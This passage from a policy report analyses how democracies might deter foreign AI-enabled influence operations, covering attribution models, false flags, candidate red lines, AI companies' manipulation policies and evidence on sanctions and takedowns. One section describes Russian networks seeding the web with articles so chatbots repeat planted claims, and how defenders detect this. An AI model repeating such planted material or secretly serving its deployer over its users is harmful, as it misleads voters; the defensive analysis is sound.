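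### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

Even reliable detection of a campaign does not identify who is responsible. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, point out that an aggressor is deterred only if it thinks it might be caught. Satellites that detect missile launches and laboratories that analyze nuclear material make a secret nuclear attack very risky. The paper warns that AI might help create weapons whose origins are hard to trace, or produce disinformation that hides who carried out an attack.

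*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) formally models this problem for cyberattacks. A defender faces several possible attackers and sees only imperfect evidence of what they have done. The defender can make three kinds of mistake, all of which have happened.

- A false alarm is an apparent attack that never took place. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an attempt to break into its voter database, but hackers working for Michigan's Democratic Party had been running a test.
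- A detection failure is an attack that the defender misses. Iran blamed faulty parts and incompetent engineers while Stuxnet, a piece of malicious software, was damaging its centrifuges.
- A misidentification is an attack blamed on the wrong party. In 1998 American officials first attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq. Three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel were responsible.

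In the model, the defender wants to punish the guilty and spare the innocent. If it gains y from punishing a suspect but loses 1 if the suspect is innocent, it punishes when it thinks the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. With y = 0.25, for example, it has to be more than 75 percent sure.

A potential attacker compares its gain from attacking with how much the attack would raise its risk of punishment. A state that does nothing may still be punished by mistake. If a state faces a 40 percent chance of punishment after an attack and a 15 percent chance without one, attacking adds only 25 percentage points of risk. False accusations therefore weaken the incentive to refrain from attacking.

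In the model, each attacker's activity also affects how much the others attack. Suppose two states each produce ten forgeries a year and investigators cannot tell them apart, so each state is responsible for half. If one increases its output to 40, the other's share falls to 20 percent. The defender becomes less willing to punish the quieter state, which can then do more. Baliga and colleagues conclude that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, every other attacker does too. They criticize the American strategy of 2018 for focusing on China and Russia, because other states can attack more while suspicion falls on those two, and the added attacks in turn make China and Russia less suspect.

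Commercial networks already carry both Russian and Chinese material, which seriously complicates tracing influence operations to a state. This overlap also gives a government a reason to investigate minor offenders, because each one it can identify confidently or rule out leaves fewer suspects for the remaining activity.

### When better detection weakens deterrence

In the model, deterrence always grows stronger when the defender reduces false alarms, detects more attacks whose author is clear, or detects more attacks of every kind while its ability to identify the culprit stays the same. Deterrence can also grow stronger when the defender misses an attack that it would not have traced to the real culprit, because detecting that attack would only confuse the evidence against others.

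Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the additional attacks are hard to attribute. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as possible attackers. Iran punishes only when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first, it misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest look Israeli. A third of Saudi attacks go unnoticed, a third look Israeli, and a third are unmistakably Saudi. Israel attacks in 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50 percent. When an attack looks Israeli, the chance that Israel was responsible is therefore about 76 percent, just enough for Iran to act.

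Now suppose Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. Deterrence fails in steps.

1. Evidence that points to Saudi Arabia used to be conclusive. It is now right only 38 percent of the time, so Iran stops punishing Saudi Arabia.
2. Saudi Arabia no longer fears punishment and attacks at every opportunity.
3. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, and there are now more of them. Evidence that points to Israel falls to about 62 percent reliability, so Iran stops punishing Israel as well.
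4. Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

Iran detects more than it did before but deters nobody. A security service might get a similar result if it buys software that finds thousands of suspicious accounts but doesn't help identify who runs them.

Pursuing certainty can also backfire, even with only one suspect. In another example, the United States is watching for attacks by North Korea. An attack leaves traces of North Korean servers three-quarters of the time, but such traces also appear a quarter of the time when North Korea has done nothing. The United States is willing to retaliate if it is at least 50 percent sure. If North Korea attacks with probability p, the probability that it is guilty when traces appear is 3p/(1 + 2p), which is 50 percent when p is one quarter. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks at that rate. If it attacked less often, the United States would dismiss the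 traces as false alarms, and North Korea would have reason to attack more.

American investigators then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in a quarter of all attacks. When they find it, they are certain that North Korea is guilty. When they find server traces without the code, they are less sure than before, because a real attack might well have included it. If North Korea attacks with probability p, the probability of guilt in those cases is now 2p/(1 + p), which reaches 50 percent only when p is one-third. North Korea therefore attacks a third of the time instead of a quarter. The United States always retaliates when it finds the code, but when it finds only server traces, it now retaliates one-third of the time instead of two-thirds.

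AI providers' logs could have the same effect as that piece of code. If logs conclusively exposed a few operations, ministers might start to demand them in every case, and an operator who used a private AI model would leave none. But the theoretical model does not imply that less evidence is generally better. If the number of attacks stays the same, more evidence always helps a defender punish accurately, so the overall result depends on how attackers adjust.

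The model fits slow campaigns imperfectly. It treats each attack as a separate event and assumes that a defender who knew the culprit would want to retaliate, but many governments would rather let a small influence operation pass even if they knew who was behind it. Baliga and colleagues leave open whether defenders would save their retaliation for the largest attacks and tolerate constant minor ones, which is the situation slow campaigns exploit.

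### How sure should a government be?

A government can avoid waiting for perfect proof by deciding beforehand how much confidence each response requires. Diaz proposes four levels.

| Response | Examples | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Collecting intelligence, quiet diplomatic signals | Low to medium |
| Contain | Protecting targets and disrupting proxies without naming a state | Medium |
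| Deter and respond | Public blame, targeted sanctions, expulsions | High, but not legal proof |
| Transform | Comprehensive sanctions, lasting changes to alliances | Very high |

Diaz also wants early steps to be reversible, so that a government can act before it is certain and undo them if it was wrong. Fixed levels would save time among allies, who apply different standards of evidence and may otherwise have to renegotiate after every incident. They would also make it harder for ministers to demand more proof just to avoid a quarrel.

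Confidence ratings such as "high" leave room for disagreement, so a government might attach numbers to them. Suppose analysts put the odds that a certain state is running a campaign at 1 to 20, then find five clues, each three times as likely if the state is responsible as if it is not. If the clues are independent, each one triples the odds, which rise to 243 to 20, or about 92 percent. If four of the clues came from one purchased set of accounts, those four would count as one, and the odds would be only 9 to 20, or about 31 percent. A government that wrongly treated the clues as independent could therefore publicly accuse a state that is probably not responsible.

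Baliga and colleagues support committing in advance to a retaliation policy, but not to retaliating more often after every incident. In one of their examples, the defender sees either strong evidence or weak evidence that is equally likely with or without an attack. If the defender decides only after seeing the evidence, it retaliates half the time in both cases. The best advance commitment is to retaliate 75 percent of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence. This is just enough to deter an attacker with little to gain. Because attacks become rarer, a larger share of the weak evidence consists of false alarms.

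Their results weigh somewhat against a ladder of mild responses. In their model, adding a more damaging form of retaliation always improves deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because an uncertain defender may use the mild option where it would otherwise have used the strong one. The risk therefore depends on what the government would have done without the mild option. Governments usually do nothing about false accounts, so a modest response to them is more likely to add to deterrence than to replace something stronger.

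Publishing confidence levels for attribution may not convince an attacker that the defender can reach them. Edwards et al. (2017) note that states have an incentive to exaggerate how well they can attribute cyberattacks, so rivals have reason to doubt such claims. A government can answer those doubts by publishing evidence, but that may reveal its sources. Diaz suggests agreeing in advance on the kinds of intelligence that officials may release and the kinds they must protect.

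### False flags

A false-flag operation is an attack designed to implicate someone other than the attacker. American officials concluded that Russian military intelligence attacked computers during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics and used North Korean internet addresses to shift suspicion. North Korea was a plausible culprit because it had already hacked Sony Pictures.

Baliga and colleagues find that attackers prefer to imitate states that are aggressive or easy to detect, identify or copy. Investigators readily blame such a state, which takes suspicion off the imitator. This is a problem for methods that link new incidents to known habits. Researchers recognized the forged Talarico video partly because the Storm-1516 network reuses its techniques, but anyone can study those techniques in public reports. A language model could make imitation easier by copying another group's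 style in a language the operator does not speak.

The possibility of a false flag also helps guilty states avoid blame. Investigators traced Titan Rain, a series of intrusions into American computer systems, to addresses in China. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* notes that experts suspected the Chinese government, but that private Chinese hackers or another country laying a false trail might have been responsible. A state with a bad reputation can always claim that it was framed, and sometimes the claim will be true.

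In the port case, the large state is the obvious suspect because it wants the agreement to end. Others could exploit that suspicion by imitating it, so accounts that write in its usual style should be treated as weak evidence without payment records or intercepted orders. The smaller state may need an ally's intelligence service to get that evidence, and if it asks only after the forged videos appear, the evidence may arrive too late for the vote.

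## Which red lines for AI influence operations could be detected when crossed?

Red lines are easiest for a defender to check when they prohibit specific acts, such as publishing a false polling date, and hardest when they depend on how many minds or votes a campaign changed. Either way, the defender must show which state was responsible before it can punish anyone.

### Six kinds of line

The table rates six kinds of red line on the four weaknesses described earlier. The ratings are rough judgments and cover only the act itself, because tracing it to a state is difficult in every case.

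| Line | Arbitrary | Imprecise | Incomplete | Unverifiable | How someone would observe a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect: opinion or votes changed | Severe, since any percentage is a guess | Some | Severe, since failed attempts go unpunished | Severe | Polls and election results, which cannot isolate the cause |
| Content: false or synthetic material | Slight | Severe for "false", some for "synthetic" | Severe, since true or human-made material passes | Some | Marks in files, forensic tests, a denial by the person shown |
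| Conduct: false voting instructions, posing as officials, covert state-run personas | Slight | Slight for voting instructions, some for personas | Some, since real people can do the work | Slight for voting instructions, severe for personas | The election calendar; account, hosting and payment records |
| Scale: number of automated accounts | Severe | Some | Severe, since a few well-placed accounts pass | Some, since only platforms hold the data | Counts by social media companies |
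| Target and timing: election offices, or the weeks before a vote | Some | Slight | Severe, since earlier acts pass | Slight | The date and target of the act |
| Tampering with AI systems: planting material for chatbots to repeat | Slight | Severe unless the line defines planting | Some | Some, since the purpose is hard to prove | Repeated questions to chatbots; records of which software visits a website |

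### Effects on opinion and votes

To enforce a red line based on a campaign's effect on votes, a government would have to know how people would have voted without the campaign. *The Role of Russian Disinformation in the 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2025) concluded that nobody can quantify the campaigns' impact from the election results. It found that the themes of Russian disinformation correlated with the rhetoric of Eurosceptic parties that gained ground, but Russian operators may choose themes already popular with those parties' voters.

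Polls would not reliably show a campaign's effect either. Suppose an influence campaign lowers a candidate's support by half a percentage point, from about 50 percent. A government comparing one poll from before the campaign with one from after would need about 157,000 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, whereas an ordinary poll has about 1,000. Even if the government detected a fall, a debate or a rise in food prices might have caused it.

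Researchers can measure such effects in an experiment because they control who sees what. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a test, much like that of Hackenburg and colleagues, that also observes what participants do afterward. A real electorate has no control group, so an effect threshold can make sense as a test for an AI product before release but would be nearly useless in a threat to another state.

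### Content and scale

The European Union now requires AI companies to mark what their systems produce, which may make red lines on content easier to enforce. The rules took effect on August 2, 2026, and about 190 organizations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. A mark can show that a cooperative company's model made a file, but an operator can use a model that adds no mark, so a missing mark doesn't reveal where a file came from. A mark also doesn't show that the content is false or foreign, since a newspaper may use the same model to draft honest articles.

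The most enforceable red lines on content cover a narrow type of forgery. Two EU bans that took effect on December 2, 2026 cover AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without consent and systems that make child sexual abuse material (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). A fake sexual video of a candidate could come under these bans, but the forged Talarico video would not, because it showed a man making an accusation.

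A red line based on the scale of an operation would need data that governments mostly lack. *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*, an article in The Regulatory Review, reports that members of the US Congress wrote to social media companies in October 2025 to ask how many bots they had. It also cites a study that attributed about a quarter of activity on Twitter to amplification by bots, so a limit on automated accounts would catch many that have nothing to do with a foreign government. Such a limit could also miss the most dangerous accounts. Leaked GoLaxy documents included a dossier on 117 members of Congress, and a few dozen convincing personas aimed at those members might matter more than 100,000 accounts that nobody reads.

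### The people whom conduct lines miss

An advantage of a red line on conduct is that it is crossed as soon as someone acts. For example, if a video shows an election official giving instructions, investigators can ask that official whether it is real.

Covert personas are harder to detect, because investigators must show both that the person does not exist and that a state runs the account. They sometimes succeed, as in July 2024, when the US Department of Justice disrupted a Kremlin-backed network that included "Sue Williamson" and "Ricardo Abbott", two AI-generated personas posing as Americans with pro-Russian opinions. The Regulatory Review calls this "a rare win".

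An operator can get around a ban on false personas by using real people. Brandt describes several Russian methods in the Council on Foreign Relations article on the Talarico video. In 2016 Russia used a false persona to place articles on independent news sites. In 2020 it recruited freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for, and in 2024 it secretly paid well-known American influencers. The ban would cover the 2016 method. It would cover the 2020 recruitment only if the recruiters posed as local editors, and it would not cover the 2024 payments.

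A government could extend the red line to cover secret payments for political content. Investigators would then have to look for evidence in bank records instead of public posts, which would probably take longer. Open propaganda by a state broadcaster would still not cross the line, as most democracies would presumably prefer.

### Timing and planted material

A red line that applies only during a set period before an election is easy to check but also easy to avoid by acting early. The Talarico video appeared exactly two weeks before election day, when Texans had already been voting for a day, so a rule covering only the last ten days would have missed it. Any such period should therefore start before the first day of voting. It would also work better as a reason to respond more strongly to conduct that is already unacceptable than as a separate red line.

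Tampering with AI systems is a newer concern. *Why Europe's Safeguards Against AI Disinformation Won't Stop Russia's Next Move* (Mako, 2026) reports that Russian networks have put millions of low-quality articles on the open web so that AI companies would collect them as training data. A defender can check for planted claims by asking chatbots the same questions every day, and has to ask each one many times because answers vary. If a chatbot repeats a planted claim in 10 percent of its answers, asking once has a 10 percent chance of catching it, while asking 20 separate times has an 88 percent chance of catching it at least once.

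A chatbot's bad answer does not show that anyone planned it, as Brandt noted of the Talarico video. If a government drew its red line at the answer, it could punish an accident and overlook a deliberate attempt that failed. The publisher's behavior is better evidence of intent. If a website publishes thousands of articles a day and has almost no human readers, the articles are probably meant for machines.

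### Rules for products and threats to states

Most "red lines for AI" are rules for companies that make or use AI products. They differ from a deterrent threat, which is a warning to a foreign government about what it will lose if it acts. A product rule can still support deterrence by denial if it makes an influence operation harder to run.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 before the UN General Assembly, asked governments to agree on enforceable limits on AI uses, capabilities and behaviors that pose unacceptable risks. In December, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed what those limits might be at the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference held that year in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarizes ideas that gained notable support there, though not full consensus.

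One idea was to keep systems with "superhuman persuasion" off the market if they could shift beliefs on a scale that threatens the autonomy of a large proportion of users. Participants thought covert loyalty, where a system secretly serves its provider or deployer instead of its user, was an especially clear sign of unacceptable manipulation. They disagreed over what counts as "material" manipulation and how to prove that an AI system caused psychological harm. Several worried that companies' demands for quantifiable evidence could mean the harm is never addressed. The same problem undermines effect lines. Participants suggested comparing what people can do alone, what they can do with AI and what AI can do by itself. That would measure a system's capabilities but would not detect a state using it.

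The EU's AI Act already bans some manipulative systems. The ban has four conditions, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text.

1. The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behavior by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
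3. This causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result is significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to be.

In the port case, the forged bribery videos are deceptive and are meant to distort how people vote. The third condition is harder to meet, because someone would have to show that voters would have decided differently without the videos. The effect of false polling dates is easier to show, since a voter who arrived a day late can testify to what happened. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, so investigators have to prove the effect on a decision but not a motive.

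The ban can apply to operators outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it. However, the act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and a foreign intelligence service might claim that exemption. Even if the claim failed, a European regulator would have little power over another country's security service. Mako also complains that the act has no separate category for coordinated AI agents. A network of hundreds of agents can do harm even if each one seems harmless.

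American law has larger gaps. According to The Regulatory Review, the Federal Election Commission's authority over campaigns does not extend to foreign governments. California and several other states require automated accounts to identify themselves, but in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

Plummer proposes barring the American government from using deepfakes, invented personas and AI-amplified propaganda in large deception campaigns, and from using AI to interfere in another country's democratic processes or to watch civilians outside conflict zones. Officials could use AI to enforce sanctions or predict an adversary's wartime decisions, but only within a limited scope and with oversight. They could freely use it for early warning of threats and for protecting critical infrastructure. The categories need more work, because detecting disinformation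 appears in both the restricted and the permitted lists. Plummer wants the president to order the National Security Council's staff to develop the framework, which officials or Congress would then write into policy or law.

### What AI companies promise

AI companies have published their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and their treatment of manipulation has changed several times. The trial version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, tracked persuasion as one of four risks and graded each from low to critical. The April 2025 version tracks three areas and omits persuasion.

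OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was pleased with the update overall but criticized the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. That change also matters for influence operations, because extra training made models more persuasive in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

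In May 2026, OpenAI again included manipulation in a published framework, this time in a document about legal requirements. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that follow it to assess four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines that risk as "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and includes influence operations and election interference. But the company calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no risk tiers for it, though it does for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its work on the most serious risks.

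Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a threshold, which it calls exploratory, for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" if this would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. It recommends only moderate security for such models, partly because the harm would develop more slowly than in other areas and society could defend itself. That is reasonable for the sudden theft of a model but less reassuring for gradual coercion, where each step goes unanswered because the harm is slow.

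Google may also consider what other companies have released. If a rival's model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards, Google's release adds little risk. This argument is sound for a single release. But if every company used it, each could lower its safeguards a little because another already had, and the industry's limit would gradually loosen.

Anthropic (2026) leaves manipulation out of the capability thresholds in its voluntary safety policy but covers it in a separate framework for legal compliance. When Anthropic announced that framework in December 2025, it did not mention manipulation among the risks covered. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025), a network of pro-democracy organizations, considers the EU code too vague. The code discusses risks to democracy only in an appendix entry on harmful manipulation.

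OpenAI argues that monitoring models after release is a better way to deal with influence operations than testing them beforehand. There is a good case for this, because much of what a false persona writes is harmless in itself, and monitoring can reveal patterns that a test would miss. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported that Anthropic described nine cases in which groups created hundreds of accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary people and pushed the same political view over a week. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company's monitoring works. A foreign government that reads companies' policies may also learn how it could lose an account, but not what other consequences it would face for running a campaign.

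### Three specimen lines

The three lines below are illustrations, written for the smaller state in the port case. They address foreign governments and rely mainly on conduct. The voting line deals with a single act:

> No state may, itself or through people it pays or directs, give voters in our country a false date, place or rule for voting, or pose as one of our election officials. A single such act crosses the line. An openly published mistake does not count if the publisher corrects it within 12 hours.

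The persona line deals with conduct that adds up over a year:

> No state may run fake personas or fake local news outlets that discuss our politics, or pay others to run them. We will respond when we trace three such operations active in the same twelve months to one state, or when one operation continues for 90 days after we have asked the state behind it to end it.

The seeding line deals with tampering with AI systems:

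> No state may secretly run or fund websites that exist mainly to feed text to AI systems and that spread false claims about our elections or officials. We will respond even if no chatbot repeats the claims, and more strongly if one does.

An independent panel would decide whether a state had crossed a line. Its members could be a judge, a technical expert and an opposition nominee. The panel would have to publish its finding before any transfer of power, so that a government could not withhold evidence about its own election. The cabinet would choose a response from a published list or explain to parliament why it chose none.

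| | Voting line | Persona line | Seeding line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the act | A message that contradicts the official calendar or rules, or a denial by the official it imitates | Proof that the people or newsrooms are invented, and two independent links between the accounts or sites | Hidden ownership, few human readers, many visits by software that collects text for AI, and claims that public records disprove |
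| Confidence in the state's responsibility | None for corrections; 90 percent for penalties | 60 percent for a private request; 90 percent for penalties | None for alerting AI companies; 90 percent for penalties |
| Who decides | Election commission on the falsehood, panel on the state | Foreign minister on the request, panel on the breach | Panel |
| Response before naming a state | Text messages to voters; requests that platforms label or remove the message | A private request to stop | Alerts to AI companies; a public page with reliable information |
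| Response after naming a state | Expulsion of diplomats; asset freezes on the officials and contractors responsible | Asset freezes on contractors; expulsions if the operation continues for another 90 days | Asset freezes on the site's operators; expulsions if chatbots repeated a claim during voting |

The persona line counts operations instead of accounts because an attacker can easily divide accounts. If the large state splits 500 accounts among a dozen contractors, it may stay below a limit on accounts, but it creates more operations to count. A single operation with all 500 accounts crosses the line if it continues after a request to stop. The numbers three and 90 are still arbitrary, but the request makes it harder for the state to claim that it did not know.

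Counting several operations together compounds the uncertainty about who ran each one. If the panel is 90 percent sure about each of three operations, and any errors are independent, it can be only 73 percent sure that the same state ran all three, which is too low for penalties. If it traces a fourth operation to that state with the same confidence, the chance that the state ran at least three of the four rises to about 95 percent. These figures don't hold if all four findings rest on the same clue, such as one shared server.

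### The port case under these lines

Suppose the smaller state publishes all three lines before the campaign starts. As in the earlier example, its security service links the false accounts to the imitation newspapers in month ten. It suspects the large state strongly enough to send a private request at once.

| Step | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. False accounts | Caught in month 13 if they continue | The persona line applies because they discuss the port, even if only now and then |
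| 2. Imitation newspapers | Caught with the accounts | Accurate articles do not excuse an invented newsroom; the seeding line does not apply if the sites write mainly for people |
| 3. Forged videos | Partly caught | No line forbids forged videos as such; they count only if covert personas or false outlets spread them |
| 4. False voting instructions | Caught at once, with penalties later | The falsehood is clear within minutes, but not who is behind it |
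| 5. The ambassador's demand | Passes | It is open diplomacy, however threatening |

The smaller state would do better than it did without the lines, because it could impose penalties in month 13, before the election campaign. It could do this only if its confidence in the large state's responsibility had risen from 60 to 90 percent by then. Otherwise, it could correct the polling dates and ask platforms to act, but not punish anyone before the vote.

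The forged videos are probably the most damaging of the first three steps. A line against all forged videos of candidates would cover them, but domestic campaigners also make such videos, as Talarico's opponents did. The smaller state could instead forbid states to make or pay for them. It would then need to trace each video to its sponsor, and the large state could pass one to a local activist who did not know where it came from.

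An attacker who reads the lines will also adapt. It could close each network on the 89th day after a request and start another. If the defender takes ten months to find each network, each can run for about 13 months, and the attacker never reaches three in a year. The persona line would therefore work much better for a defender who finds networks within weeks. The attacker could also pay real local influencers, whom none of the three lines covers unless they mislead people about how to vote.

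### Lawful speech

Critics can object that such lines would endanger free speech. The First Amendment broadly protects anonymous political speech, and US courts have been skeptical of disclosure rules that discourage it, according to The Regulatory Review. The example lines limit the danger by aiming penalties at states and the people they pay. A citizen who posts under a false name or repeats a foreign claim because it seems true does not cross any of them.

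Investigators looking for the invented people also have to examine real people's accounts, and even a good detector may flag mostly innocent users. A government could also call its critics a foreign operation, so the panel includes a member the opposition nominates. The seeding line is the easiest to abuse because someone has to decide which claims about officials are false. It covers only claims that public records disprove, which means many misleading articles would not cross it.

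Requests to platforms and AI companies can also require them to make value judgments. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told reporters that AI companies are in an uncomfortable position when people expect them to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. The voting line would require little such judgment, since platforms and AI companies could check a disputed date against the official calendar.

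### Democracies that run influence operations

If a government forbids covert personas while running its own, its rivals can easily accuse it of hypocrisy. Its threat to punish violations may still be believable, because a state can punish conduct that it also practices, but allies may be less willing to join in. Plummer argues that if the United States used AI for deception, both adversaries and allies would respond in kind, and everyone would find disputes harder to calm.

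If a democracy stops its covert operations, its rivals may not stop theirs, because they cannot easily verify that it has. Plummer also concedes that too many limits could leave the United States watching its competitors rewrite the rules. A democracy unwilling to give up covert personas should probably not announce the persona line. It could still announce the voting line in good faith, since it has no obvious need to mislead another country's citizens about when to vote.

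### Models that anyone can download

AI companies can't do much of their usual monitoring on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Google notes that releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, may let people remove its safeguards. The EU's ban on manipulative systems still applies to open-source ones, but a regulator cannot see what an operator does on a private computer.

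This objection rules out any red line whose only evidence is a provider's logs. It is weaker against the example red lines. Officials can check a polling date no matter which model wrote the message. For the red line on personas, investigators would lose one of their better clues and depend more on payments, hosting and account suppliers, so attribution would probably take longer.

Detecting when the seeding line is crossed depends on a different set of companies. An operator can write its articles unseen on a private model, but it still has to put them where other AI companies' software will find them. Those companies can record which websites their software collected and which pages a chatbot used for an answer.

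## Which responses raise the attacker's costs, and is there evidence that they deter?

Several responses interrupt influence campaigns and make them more expensive to run, but there is hardly any evidence that they persuade a state to stop. When a platform deletes a campaign's accounts, it interrupts the campaign, but it deters the attacker only if the attacker then decides not to open new ones.

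*Counter-FIMI* (Colley, 2026) reviews research on whether responses raise attackers' costs and deter them, for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. It covers English-language reports and articles published since 2016 and sorts the responses into monitoring, resilience, communication, cooperation and disruption. Disruption had the weakest evidence. Most studies concern Russian operations against rich democracies, and platforms share little data on what happens after a takedown. Deterrence is even harder to measure, because governments rarely disclose that a threat changed their decisions, and a lull in operations can have many causes.

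An interrupted attacker may carry on if its expected gain still exceeds its expected cost. In an invented example, an operator has a 10 percent chance of a gain worth 100 and spends 2 on its network. Account bans halve the chance and double the spending, but the operator still expects to gain 5 for a cost of 4. Sanctions with an expected cost of 1.5 would not stop it alone, since it would expect to gain 10 for a cost of 3.5. Together, the two measures raise its expected cost to 5.5 and cut its expected gain to 5, so it does better to stop.

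| Response | How it should change the attacker's calculation |
|---|---|
| Public attribution | Removes deniability, harms the attacker's reputation and makes punishment by other states more likely |
| Sanctions and indictments | Impose losses on the people and companies that do the work, and make replacements harder to hire |
| Disruption of infrastructure | Forces the attacker to rebuild servers, web domains and supplies of accounts |
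| Account bans | Shorten the time in which a network can reach people, and add the work of replacing it |
| Resilience and early warning | Lower the chance that the campaign achieves anything |

### Naming the culprit

The usual example of successful attribution is Britain's response to the 2018 Salisbury poisoning. *Deterring Kremlin Grey Zone Aggression Against NATO*, a guest commentary for the British defense institute RUSI, describes a two-phase strategy in which British officials first established who was responsible, then broadened their account to include other operations by Russian military intelligence, using evidence that outsiders could check. The expulsions that followed disrupted Russian intelligence networks.

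They did not end Russia's covert violence in Europe. Diaz cites a count of 151 confirmed acts of sabotage directed by Russia between February 2022 and February 2026. The campaign relied on criminals recruited through Telegram. The loss of professional spies may even have encouraged Russia to hire amateurs, although the war in Ukraine is a more obvious reason for the attacks.

Attribution has an even weaker record against influence operations. The EEAS accepts that exposure "alone does not stop operations", and Colley warns that countries friendly to Russia or China may be indifferent when either is named. Attribution may be useful mainly because courts and sanctions officials need to know whom to punish.

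### Sanctions and indictments

The European Union's ban on the Russian broadcaster RT in March 2022 cut visits to RT's site from search engines by 100 percent and from social media by 70 percent, according to Colley. Total traffic worldwide fell by only 18 percent, which suggests that most readers came to the site directly or lived outside Europe. RT kept publishing by setting up mirror sites, using intermediary websites and posting clips through other YouTube channels, though these workarounds took time and money.

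Sanctions on contractors have been poorly enforced. The EU has listed about 150 people and organizations for information manipulation under its Ukraine sanctions, 12 people under its Belarus sanctions and more than 50 people and organizations under its 2024 framework on Russian destabilization. One listed organization is the Social Design Agency, a Russian company that runs the RRN media brands and took part in Doppelgänger, an operation that cloned the websites of Western newspapers. According to Colley, the research group EU DisinfoLab found in 2026 that the agency was still using hosting in the Netherlands, advertising services in Ireland and other businesses in Estonia and Germany. The agency's survival is therefore poor evidence about what a fully enforced sanction would do.

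Prosecutors can close an operation more completely when it depends on a company within their reach. In 2024 the United States charged two RT employees over a scheme that secretly paid $10 million to Tenet Media, an American company, to make videos for American audiences. Tenet shut down, and YouTube removed its channel, which had 316,000 subscribers. The case ended that operation, but it does not show that RT or the Russian government gave up the method.

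Mullins thinks that indictments, visa bans and financial penalties can deter the individuals involved, because their interests differ from the state's. For example, a web designer who wants to vacation in Spain may care about a travel ban that doesn't matter to the Kremlin. Diaz finds that prosecution deters hired saboteurs to some extent, but isn't enough unless the authorities also break up the networks behind them. If contractors become harder to find, the state must pay more for them. AI could weaken this pressure by letting an operator work with fewer people.

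### Servers, SIM cards and accounts

During the 2018 midterm elections, US Cyber Command temporarily took Russia's Internet Research Agency offline. An essay in Lawfare judged that the operation appeared to reduce the risk to the elections without any apparent blowback, but it left open whether Russia would be deterred or would improve its methods. Colley is more doubtful, because it is unclear how much the attack disrupted and such a brief outage may have conveyed weakness. Still, a short interruption can be very useful when the expected harm falls on a single day, as with false voting instructions.

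Police can also go after suppliers of fake accounts. In 2025 European authorities arrested seven people and dismantled a network responsible for 49 million fake accounts on social media and messaging services. The EEAS presents this as deterrence in practice. Shutting down such a supplier could raise the price of accounts for every operator, including those that investigators have not found. But the accounts were used for many kinds of illicit activity, and the number of arrests is not evidence that any influence operation became smaller.

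Platforms have the longest record of intervention. They removed more than 350 coordinated campaigns between 2018 and 2021, yet Colley finds little evidence that removals deterred anyone. Doppelgänger and China's Spamouflage both kept operating on a large scale after major takedowns. Many of Doppelgänger's cloned sites were crude, perhaps because the operators expected to lose them and put little work into each. In two campaigns aimed at Africa in 2025, operators kept going after Meta's first round of enforcement by using fake accounts. Colley quotes a description of this pattern as "slowdowns rather than shutdowns".

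The effect of slowing an operator down depends on how fast the platform finds each network and how fast the operator replaces it. If a platform finds and deletes each network after 30 days and a replacement takes 10 days to build, the operator is active 75 percent of the time. If AI cuts the rebuilding time to one day, the operator is active 97 percent of the time, and the platform would have to find and delete each network within three days to bring that back to 75 percent. Speed also matters because most people who engage with a post do so within a few hours. TikTok's removal of more than 13,000 inauthentic accounts active during Moldova's 2025 elections was therefore probably more useful than it would have been a month later.

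Bans by AI providers also interrupt operations, but an operator who uses several companies' models, like the one in OpenAI's Chinese case, loses little more than the time it takes to switch. No provider has published evidence that a banned state operator gave up. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because providers can't easily tell an operator who has stopped from one who has moved to a private model.

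### Warning the public first

Colley finds the strongest evidence for fact-checking, media literacy and "pre-bunking", which means telling people about a false claim or manipulative technique before they encounter it. Fact-checking tends to reduce belief in false claims, and labels may reduce how often people share them. Researchers can easily test these measures by showing different material to different groups, which partly explains why the evidence for them is better than for sanctions. The experiments measure what the audience believes, but not whether a foreign government changes its plans.

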